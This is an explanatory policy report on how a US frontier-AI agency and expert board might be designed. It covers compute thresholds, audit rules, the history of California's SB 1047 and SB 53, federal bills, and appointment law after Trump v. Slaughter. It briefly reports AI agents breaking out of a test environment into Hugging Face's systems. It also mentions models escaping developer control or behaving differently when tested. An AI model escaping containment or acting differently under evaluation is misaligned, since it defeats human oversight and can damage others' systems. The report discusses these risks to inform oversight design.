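# Designing a national AI agency and expert board: coverage thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance

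## What the agency and its expert board would do, and where the idea comes from

Several bills in the United States propose a national AI agency, a public body that would oversee the companies building the most capable AI models. The agency would have three main continuing tasks. It would set coverage thresholds, which are the amounts of computing power, money or capability above which a model or its developer falls under safety law. It would write audit rules, which are binding regulations on who may audit a developer, what the auditor must see and test, and what the report must contain. It would also publish safety guidance on preventing severe harm, though developers would have no direct obligation to follow it. Some designs add an expert board, a panel of appointed specialists with a say over what the agency issues.

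The laws behind such an agency deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and each law sets its own thresholds. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets them at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the ways a model might contribute: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

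Such a law typically requires the developers it covers to keep a safety framework, which is a set of written procedures for assessing and reducing these risks. This requirement leaves many questions open, including which developers need a framework, who checks that they follow it, and what a good one contains.

### Why legislators delegate the answers

A legislature could write all of this into the statute or delegate some of it to an agency. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, set out the agency design most fully and took the second approach. It would have covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. From 1 January 2027, a state agency would have set the computing threshold and revised it every year in light of technical developments, scientific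 literature and accepted standards.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most laws identify such models by their training compute. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that help determine how it turns an input into an output, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The smallest computing cluster that meets SB 1047's definition could perform 10²⁰ operations per second at its theoretical maximum, so it would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold. Real training runs take longer because they use only part of a machine's theoretical capacity.

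Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. But the relation between compute and danger changes as methods improve. A threshold that covers the right few models one year may later cover harmless ones, or miss a smaller model that is just as dangerous. Legislatures can amend a threshold, but they do it slowly, and only if they have time for it among their other business.

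The case for letting the agency set audit rules rests more on detail than on speed. Auditing frontier developers is new work, and it has no settled professional standards that a legislature could copy into law. SB 1047 listed what an audit report had to include and told the agency to write regulations for the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of the process. The bill also required developers to take "reasonable care" against severe harm, an open-ended standard that courts usually define after something has gone wrong. Yearly guidance would have given developers a more specific account of that standard in advance.

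A drawback of delegation is that appointed officials, whom voters cannot remove, decide which companies carry expensive legal duties. A power to tighten a rule is also usually a power to loosen it. Drafters have responded by limiting what agencies can decide. SB 1047 set its dollar amounts in the statute, subject only to inflation adjustments. One of them, a $10 million floor for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), protected people who adapt open-source models, and no agency could have changed it. The federal FRONTIER Act of 2026 goes further, at least in its July version. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that bill describes a power to raise the coverage thresholds by rule, but no power to lower them. An agency with only that power could release developers from the law but could not bring new ones in by lowering the thresholds.

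### Regulations, guidance and the powers of a board

A regulation binds the people it covers much as a statute does, and they can be penalized for breaking it. SB 1047, for example, exposed auditors to civil penalties if they intentionally or recklessly violated the agency's audit regulations. Guidance is not binding by itself. The same bill required developers to "consider" the agency's guidance, along with industry best practice and advice from federal standards bodies, but they could then choose a different approach.

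Agencies also make binding rules and guidance differently. US federal agencies generally write regulations through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a draft, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must answer the significant ones when it publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. An agency can usually issue guidance without these steps, and withdraw it as easily. Notice and comment slows down binding rules, but it also gives companies and the public a record to use in court if the agency ignored a serious objection. The FRONTIER Act's July summary sets a 180-day limit for three such rulemakings. One covers the minimum contents of safety frameworks. Another covers the licensing of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private auditors licensed by the government to judge whether a developer's safety measures are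 adequate. The third would define when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger new duties.

An expert board can have several roles in this work. An advisory board gives opinions that the agency may disregard. An approving board can veto what the agency drafts, so nothing takes effect until the board agrees. A rule-writing board is itself the regulator, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, where commissioners vote to adopt rules that staff have drafted.

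Under the final version of SB 1047, the threshold regulations, the audit regulations and, unusually, the voluntary guidance all needed approval from the Board of Frontier Models. A board with only this power can reject a bad rule but can't draft a better one, so it matters what happens when it refuses. For thresholds, the original figure of 10²⁶ operations would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a new one. The audit rules had no comparable fallback. Developers would still have had to hire an auditor every year, but the auditor would have had only the statute's short list and a general reference to "best practices" to follow. If the board had split over guidance, developers would have had only the standard of reasonable care and whatever advice federal bodies and industry groups had published.

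### The rise and fall of California's board

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in the California Legislature on 7 February 2024. The version published on 3 July called for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, within the state's existing Government Operations Agency. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would directly supervise the division.

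Besides updating the thresholds and issuing guidance, the division would have reviewed developers' yearly certificates of compliance, published anonymised reports of safety incidents, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and charged fees to cover its costs. It would also have had to draft model jury instructions for trials under the act and describe the kinds of AI event that might amount to a state of emergency. Two advisory committees would have worked alongside it, one on emergencies and one on open-source AI. The July amendments reduced its role in audits, replacing a plan for it to accredit auditors for three-year terms with non-binding advice on good auditing practice.

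In August Wiener abolished the division. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead", so the amendments moved the division's three most important responsibilities to the Government Operations Agency itself. These were the compute threshold, the safety guidance and the rules for auditors, which Wiener kept when he had to cut the regulator to its minimum. Compliance statements and incident reports went to the Attorney General. The final text omits the fees, the jury instructions and the emergency committee.

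Calvin was writing as an advocate and presented the package as a set of concessions, but two of the changes made the scheme stricter, or at least more cumbersome. The advice to auditors became binding regulation, and the board grew from five members to nine, with new seats for specialists in weapons, infrastructure security and AI safety. The board's role also changed. In July it had supervised a division with a staff and a stream of reports from developers, but after August it passed judgement on drafts from an agency with many other duties.

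The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. That objection concerns the coverage threshold more than the institutions around it. Newsom also wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and convened a working group of experts to lay the groundwork. The group published its final report in June 2025.

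Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It created no expert board. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. Each of the delegated tasks was weakened or dropped. An earlier draft had let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. Under the enacted version, the state's Department of Technology instead makes recommendations to the Legislature in a yearly report, first due by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature decides. Legislators also dropped the independent audits that the earlier draft would have required from 2030. Instead of official guidance on reducing risk, the law requires large developers to publish a framework, including how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice.

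SB 53 dropped more than the agency and its board, so comparing it with SB 1047 cannot show that they caused the earlier bill to fail. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 also left out the duty to be able to shut a model down, the obligations that applied before training began, and penalties that rose with the cost of the computing power. Any of these could have mattered more to the governor. Still, opponents attacked delegated power twice, and legislators gave some of it up each time.

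### The federal proposals

Proposals in Congress have kept the agency and have mostly placed it in the Department of Commerce. The main ones, in order of date:

- **19 December 2024:** Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.
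- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, unveiled the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.
- **23 July 2026:** The same two members and four others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents as a national framework with duties that rise with the size of the developer.
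- **July 2026:** Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act dates from the same month.
- **19 November 2026:** Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, as Targeted News Service reported.
- **19 November 2026:** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes as a floor that states may exceed.

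None of these had become law by early December 2026. The Romney bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after its introduction. Only parts of the Great American AI Act survive. Its sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the parts that concerned the Commerce Department into the FRONTIER Act, Capitol Releases reports. Obernolte also has a bill that would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models and writes voluntary standards. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

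The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has moved more slowly than its sponsors wanted. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, responded by seeking new language on containment and a September markup, the session at which committee members amend a bill and vote on it. On 16 September, Trahan and Beyer were still pressing House leaders to take up AI at once (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Two months later, Trahan was revising the bill.

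The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, previously only an outline, released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. That week Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act as the three serious frontier AI bills now before Congress, leaving out Warner's bill. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

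No federal proposal has clearly adopted California's idea of an approving board. The Romney bill relied on the office's own staff for expertise and required them to cover AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act gives the rulemaking power to one official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and describes no board.

Time is short for all of these proposals, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and its unfinished bills lapse with it. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors may therefore start work before any federal statute sets their qualifications or what they must examine.

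## The agency's legal form and its place in government

A legislature has to choose the agency's legal form before anyone can set a threshold or license an auditor. It has four main options. It can add an office to an existing department, as most of the federal bills do with the Department of Commerce. It can create a commission whose members vote on rules, like the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception. It can fund a technical institute that tests models and publishes advice but can't bind anyone. Or it can let a private body draft standards for a public regulator to approve. The United States uses this last form to oversee company auditors. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), nominally a private nonprofit corporation, and put it under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

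How much control politicians have over the agency depends largely on who appoints its head, who can dismiss that person, and whose signature makes a rule binding.

| Body | Who appoints the head | Who can dismiss the head | Who signs binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Great American AI Act draft | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | The Director or the Secretary, depending on the subject |
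| Under Secretary for AI Security, in the July FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | The Under Secretary |
| Office of AI Security, in the revised FRONTIER Act | President, with Senate consent | President | Depends on the final text |
| AI centre in Obernolte's H.R. 9363 | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its parent department | Its parent department | Nobody |
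| EU AI Office | European Commission | European Commission, within EU staff rules | European Commission |
| Independent commission, such as the FTC | President, with Senate consent | President, at will since June 2026 | The commissioners, by vote |
| PCAOB | SEC | SEC | The board drafts and the SEC approves |

The bills that let the Secretary of Commerce fill the post have no clause on removing the official. Under a long-standing default rule, the power to appoint an official includes the power to remove that official unless a statute provides otherwise (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Whether the President could fire such an official directly is unsettled.

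### Offices inside an existing department

CAISI exists only by decision of the Commerce Department, which set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Congress voted on neither step. The June discussion draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have established it in law. The Secretary of Commerce would have had 60 days to establish the centre, after consulting the White House science office and the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, and three more months to appoint a Director. The draft listed no qualifications for the Director and did not require Senate confirmation. The centre would have expired after three years.

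The draft also gave CAISI two jobs that are hard to combine. Developers let CAISI test their models voluntarily, and to encourage this the draft barred any government from using what a company shared with CAISI to regulate that company. But the same section told CAISI to license auditors and refer problems in their reports to the Attorney General. CAISI would have had to keep any alarming findings from voluntary tests out of its regulatory work. Read literally, the bar on regulatory use might even have stopped CAISI from disciplining an auditor over documents the auditor had filed.

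The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dropped CAISI and gave the work to a new officer, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. In the July text, item 21 of the definitions creates the post and adds only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. This is a thin basis for an official who would hold the act's rulemaking power and license the IVOs. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on granting and revoking auditors' licences, but the Under Secretary would decide. The Secretary would keep the emergency power to suspend a model.

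The president nominates and the Senate confirms all of Commerce's other under secretaries. The same would apply to the head of the office in the Romney bill of 2024, whom MeriTalk described as a White House-nominated under secretary. It's unclear whether the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act meant to depart from this practice or just carried over the appointment clause they had written for CAISI's Director. Under Trahan's November revision, a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary would instead run an Office of AI Security.

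The title is one level lower, but the holder would have a firmer position. Senators could question the nominee in public, extract commitments and refuse consent. Confirmation often takes months, so if the 180-day deadline for the first rules survives the revision, much of that time could pass before the office has a confirmed head. The President can also dismiss an assistant secretary at any time, even after Senate confirmation.

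The European Union chose the same form. Its AI Office is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office's staff do the technical work, but the Commission adopts changes to the compute threshold and imposes the fines. The Commission appoints an official to head the Office and can reassign that person, though EU staff rules make dismissal harder than it would be at Commerce.

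Both hosts also have the job of promoting the industry. The Commission wants European AI companies to grow, and the Commerce Department exists to help American business. The Great American AI Act draft listed five purposes for CAISI. Continued American leadership in AI research and evaluation came first, faster "secure innovation and adoption" second, and measuring and mitigating national security risks fourth. The order has little legal force, but it gives a fair idea of what a Secretary of Commerce would expect from the Director. A separate agency would escape this pressure but lose the budget, lawyers and cabinet-level sponsor that a department provides.

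### Institutes that test and advise

Obernolte's other bill, H.R. 9363, takes the opposite approach to regulatory power. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would place a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Secretary, acting through the official who runs NIST, would have to appoint a Director with suitable experience. The Director would have no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. Developers could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests of their models, with the same guarantee that no government would use their information to regulate them. That guarantee is consistent with the rest of this bill because the centre has no regulatory role.

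The UK's AI Security Institute has a similar design but no statutory basis. Ministers created it in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and renamed it in 2025. It issues no binding rules, and it built up its testing work through agreements with developers.

This form lets a government start quickly and gather expertise before it knows what to require. An institute can also publish safety guidance, one of the agency's three tasks, without any further power. It can supply evidence for thresholds and audit rules, but another body must issue them. H.R. 9363 partly reflects this limit by allowing the Secretary to study whether the centre should leave NIST and become a separate agency within the department, and what additional authority it should have.

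In June 2026, OpenAI's blueprint for federal law proposed a halfway form, in which testing is compulsory but the tester can't act on a bad result. As Khan noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a markup of that blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind only as far as CAISI had enough staff to keep pace with developers. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a regime like the one for aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

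### What the Supreme Court has left of the independent commission

For about ninety years, the commission had one clear advantage over an office in a department, because the President could not fire its members over policy. Congress typically gave commissioners fixed terms and allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court approved this for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), on the theory that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and so not really executive.

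That protection ended on 29 June 2026 with the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without alleging any of the permitted grounds. Slaughter sued, but the Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution vests all executive power in the President, who must therefore be able to remove at will anyone who wields part of it. He wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The opinion identified three powers that make the FTC executive: issuing rules with the force of law, deciding cases against companies in its own hearings, and suing in federal court.

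An AI agency would have the first of these powers, because a regulation that sets a coverage threshold or says what an auditor must examine has the force of law. The President could therefore remove commissioners who vote on such rules at will, whatever term the statute gave them. A clause protecting them from removal would probably not invalidate the rest of the act, since in earlier cases the Court struck out the protection and left the agency in place.

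The ruling leaves some exceptions, but they offer little to a drafter who wants an independent AI regulator. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the limits on removing Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case. On either account, a new AI commission has no comparable history to invoke. The Court also left aside the status of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court.

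A third exception, for bodies with no executive power, is more useful. The majority pointed to functions "of an investigative and informative nature", which may help Congress to legislate. A body that tested models, published guidance and recommended thresholds might qualify if Congress enacted the thresholds itself, and its members could then perhaps keep their protected terms. Under California's SB 53, a state department already reports in this way and leaves the decisions to the legislature. Thresholds would take longer to set and change under this arrangement, and speed is the main reason for delegating them.

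In dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that the majority had upset more than a century of practice and had no principled reason to spare the Federal Reserve. The majority replied that independent agencies are independent of the President but not of politics, since members of Congress influence them in the President's place. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, went further in a concurring opinion and questioned the ideal of neutral expertise. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have owed his job mainly to party loyalty and perhaps to close ties with timber companies that the FTC had investigated. Gorsuch also asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power had it known that Presidents would come to control them. Legislators drafting an AI bill in late 2026 know that Presidents control these agencies, and have to decide how much power to delegate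 with that in mind.

Congress can still make a commission harder for the President to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for a valid vote, and supermajority voting. On a five-member commission with three members from the President's party, a four-vote requirement would give the other party a veto. Both devices can stop a President from pushing through a weak audit rule, but because they only block action, they do nothing against a President who wants no audit rules. That President can fire enough members to leave the commission without a quorum, then keep the seats empty. The damage depends on which duties the statute keeps in force in the meantime, as it does when an approving board refuses its consent.

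A commission no longer protects the agency from the White House, but it still has advantages over a single Under Secretary as a way of making decisions. Its members have different backgrounds and must vote in public, and those who are outvoted can publish dissents.

### Copying California's board at national level

A national version of SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models would face a problem under a different part of the Constitution. The bill had the Governor appoint five of the board's nine members and legislative leaders appoint the other four. California's courts allow this. In *Marine Forests Society v. California Coastal Commission* (2005), the state's Supreme Court upheld a powerful land-use commission even though legislative leaders chose most of its voting members.

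Federal law is stricter. Under the Appointments Clause, the President appoints officers of the United States with the Senate's consent. For "inferior" officers, those who work under a superior's supervision, Congress may instead give the choice to the President alone, the courts or the head of a department. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court applied this clause to the Federal Election Commission, where congressional leaders had chosen four of the six voting members. The Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer and must be appointed in one of these ways, so Congress can't make the appointment itself. The commission could keep investigating and collecting information, but it could not make rules or bring enforcement cases until Congress changed how its members were appointed, which it did within months.

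The Supreme Court has treated a veto over another body's decisions as a share in governing, so it is a weak defence of California's board to say that it would only have approved or rejected what others wrote. When Congress transferred two Washington airports to a regional authority, it insisted on a review board of nine members of Congress with a veto over the authority's main decisions. The Court struck that board down in 1991. The facts differ, since SB 1047's legislative appointees would not have been legislators. But by the Court's reasoning, a board whose refusal can stop a federal threshold or audit rule also shares in governing, and it has at least as much authority as the 1976 election commissioners.

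A national version therefore has three workable designs, each of which gives something up:

- The President nominates all nine members and the Senate confirms them. The board can then have a final veto, but after *Slaughter* the President can fire any member who uses it.
- The Secretary of Commerce appoints them. Their votes can then have legal effect only if the Secretary can overrule them.
- Anyone appoints them, congressional leaders included, and the board only gives advice.

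The second design follows from two recent Supreme Court rulings. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court held that patent judges appointed by a department head could not issue final decisions, because officials whose decisions no superior can review need Senate confirmation. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), it upheld a panel of 16 volunteer medical experts whose ratings decide which preventive services insurers must cover free of charge. The Court reasoned that the Secretary of Health could dismiss the panel's members at will and block their recommendations before they took effect. The ruling also bears on the July FRONTIER Act, because a Secretary may appoint an Under Secretary who writes binding rules so long as the Secretary supervises the work. Adding a sentence to the Act that lets the Secretary review those rules would remove most of the doubt about whether it meets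 that condition.

The third design has a precedent in AI policy. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021. *Buckley* did not bar these appointments because the commission could only make recommendations. If Congress wants its leaders to have some say in appointments to a board with more than advisory power, the safest option is to let them suggest names that the President is free to ignore.

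### Private members and private standard-setters

Boards like California's reserve seats for people from industry, which raises a further problem if those people keep their private jobs. A company employee properly appointed to a public office is an officer in that role, and conflict-of-interest law applies. Private persons who bind others without such an appointment have a much weaker legal basis for doing so.

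The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the larger coal producers, in agreement with miners' representatives, fix wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that this gave some companies power over competitors with often opposing interests. An AI board on which two or three leading developers could outvote a public official on audit costs for smaller rivals would be open to the same objection.

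Four years later the Court accepted a revised coal law. Boards of producers still proposed minimum prices, but a public commission could approve, reject or change them. Courts have broadly followed this distinction since. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed the federal communications regulator to rely on a private company's financial projections for a telephone subsidy fund, because the regulator kept the decision. One awkward precedent is *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), which let federal tobacco inspections begin in a market only after two-thirds of the growers had voted for them. A drafter could cite it in defence of a private veto. But the growers were voting on whether a ready-made federal rule should apply to their own market, which is quite different from a small appointed panel ruling on every regulation an agency drafts.

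The most practical lesson comes from horse racing, where Congress in 2020 put a private authority in charge of safety and drug rules and told the FTC to approve any rule consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court struck the scheme down in November 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules on policy grounds. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to write and modify rules itself, and another appeals court upheld the amended version in 2023. A private body that drafted audit standards for AI would need a public supervisor with the same power to rewrite its work. The supervisor would also need expertise in frontier models, because without it the supervisor would approve whatever it received.

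The PCAOB meets the constitutional test more easily because the SEC appoints its members and must approve its rules. It was also challenged in court. Its members once had two layers of job protection, since the SEC could remove them only for cause and the SEC's own commissioners were understood to be protected as well. The Supreme Court struck down the board members' protection in 2010, and the board continued to operate. This form is attractive for AI because a nominally private body can pay market salaries and hire quickly, while the public regulator remains accountable for the rules.

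### Whether a new agency is needed

Opponents of a new agency point to the regulators that already exist. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical software, transport regulators deal with self-driving cars, and the FTC can pursue a company that lies about its product's safety. These bodies know their industries, while a single AI regulator would have to learn every industry. The UK government took this view in its 2023 white paper, which left AI to existing regulators and warned that a new cross-sector regulator would cause confusion.

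The argument is strong for AI in general but weak for catastrophic risk. A general-purpose model that can help someone make a pathogen is not a medical device or a vehicle, and the danger can arise before anyone has built a product on it. The FTC could punish a developer for breaking the promises in its safety framework, but it has no clear power to declare the promises inadequate. Existing powers can be stretched. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used a Cold War-era defence production law to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. A president could also withdraw the White House's current demand that developers hire auditors.

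The complaint about duplication is fairer, and it applies to parts of the federal proposals. The July FRONTIER Act would create a second AI office in the Commerce Department but does not mention CAISI, which already has the testing relationships that the new office would need. H.R. 9363 does require its centre to avoid repeating NIST's other AI work. The obvious solution is to build on CAISI, as the June draft did, and to avoid mixing voluntary tests with enforcement by separating the two inside the organisation.

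Compliance costs could hurt innovation by falling hardest on companies trying to catch up. Khan compares audit and testing requirements to a tollbooth that incumbents can afford and newcomers may not. She adds that a body able to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with. The July text from the House of Representatives limits the burden on newcomers by exempting most companies. A developer owes a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit only if, over three years, it has taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Review by a licensed IVO applies only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A startup that has spent $1 billion on AI development can probably afford an audit. Company influence is harder to prevent, because any regulator of this industry will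 depend on the few companies that understand it.

The agency would regulate only a few companies, which also favors a small office of experts, perhaps smaller than some of the bills imply. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that, with so few, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry that the government would first have to build.

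Together, the objections weaken the case for a new organisation more than the case for new powers. No existing federal body clearly has the authority to set thresholds and write audit rules for frontier developers, and some body needs that authority if those tasks are to be done. Whether it should go to a new office or an enlarged CAISI is a question of management, and reasonable drafters have already changed their minds about it twice in six months.

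### Whether federal rules replace state law

The remaining objection is that a national agency would end useful experiments in the states, but creating an agency doesn't by itself remove state law. California, New York and Illinois have all moved ahead of Congress on frontier AI, and OpenAI's blueprint treats their laws as a model to copy and then displace. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can choose how far to extend this displacement, called preemption, beyond such conflicts. It can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops them from adding requirements.

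The Great American AI Act draft came close to setting a full ceiling on the regulation of AI model development. It would have displaced state and local laws aimed specifically at that subject for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. It would have spared laws of general application, common-law claims such as negligence, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. Courts would have had to settle many disputes over the line between development and deployment. For example, California's SB 53 makes developers publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and a lawyer could describe that duty as regulating either one.

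The July FRONTIER Act had a narrower ceiling. Nat Purser of AVERI, a policy group, welcomed the narrower ceiling in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The November revision and the SAFE AI Act set only a floor.

A ceiling suits companies better, because they would otherwise have to follow several sets of rules, and it makes some sense for models that developers release nationwide on the same day. Its worst problem is timing, since Congress could, as Khan warns, override working state laws before the federal replacement functions. The June draft would not have required a federal safety framework from developers until a year after enactment. If preemption had begun at once, Californians could have lost SB 53's framework requirement for most of that year with nothing in its place. The centre and the preemption clause would both then have expired two years later. Congress could avoid the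 gap by delaying preemption until the federal rules are in force.

*Slaughter* strengthens the case for a floor. A President can now replace the people who write the federal rules, whether they sit on a commission or in a department, and under a ceiling no state could set stricter rules than theirs. Any ceiling also has to specify whether states may again regulate developers whom a higher threshold releases from federal duties, or whether those developers have no duties at either level.

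## Who sits on the expert board and how its votes add up

SB 1047 reserved seven of the nine seats on its Board of Frontier Models for people with specified backgrounds and left the other two open. The California Legislature divided the appointments as follows.

| Seat | Who appoints | Senate confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the open-source community | Governor | Yes |
| A member of the AI industry | Governor | Yes |
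| An expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor | Yes |
| An expert in AI safety | Governor | Yes |
| An expert in cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor | Yes |
| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly | No |
| Two members with no required background | Senate Rules Committee | No |

The Senate would have had a say over seven of the nine seats, because it would have confirmed the Governor's five nominees and its Rules Committee would have chosen two more. The Assembly's leader would have chosen the two academics. A ban on financial interests in regulated companies would have kept most employees of the leading developers out of the industry seat. The Governor would probably have filled it with someone from a smaller firm or someone who had left a large one and sold their shares.

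### What the members would know

Three of the seats correspond to "critical harms" listed in the bill. The weapons expert's seat corresponds to mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The cybersecurity expert's seat corresponds to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The safety expert's seat corresponds to equally severe harm from a model that acts with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person.

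The open-source and industry seats differ from the others because their holders, though knowledgeable, would come from groups that gain or lose by the board's decisions. The table below lists what each background could contribute to the board's three tasks.

| Background | Coverage thresholds | Audit rules | Safety guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | How much computing outside teams spend on fine-tuning released models | How to audit a model whose weights are already public | Which safeguards survive when anyone can modify the model |
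| AI industry | What training runs cost and how developers count operations | What records developers keep and how long an audit takes | Which measures engineers can realistically apply |
| Weapons | Whether smaller, specialised models already give dangerous help | Whether a test measures real progress towards a weapon | Which kinds of assistance need the tightest limits |
| AI safety | How later modification changes what a model can do | Whether a model might behave differently during a test | How to monitor and limit autonomous behaviour |
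| Infrastructure cybersecurity | What level of hacking ability threatens a power grid | Whether an auditor has properly checked the protection of model weights | How to prevent theft and respond to a break-in |
| Academic AI research | Whether published trends support a new figure | Whether the testing methods are statistically sound | Whether the evidence supports a recommended measure |

The oddest gap is that no seat is reserved for an auditor. The board would have approved binding audit rules every year with no guarantee that any member had conducted an audit, in any industry. The weapons seat is also very broad, since one person would have had to cover four fields, and a specialist in engineered viruses may know little about nuclear material.

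Labour unions, consumer groups and civil rights organisations have no seat either. The bill did list labour organisations, ethicists and consumer advocates among the possible members of a separate 14-person consortium that would plan a public computing cluster. It also required the agency to consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies when drafting thresholds and audit rules. That list was open-ended, so the agency could have consulted unions and consumer groups too, but it had no duty to. The Senate Rules Committee could have used its two open seats to fill some of these gaps.

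### A veto but no pen

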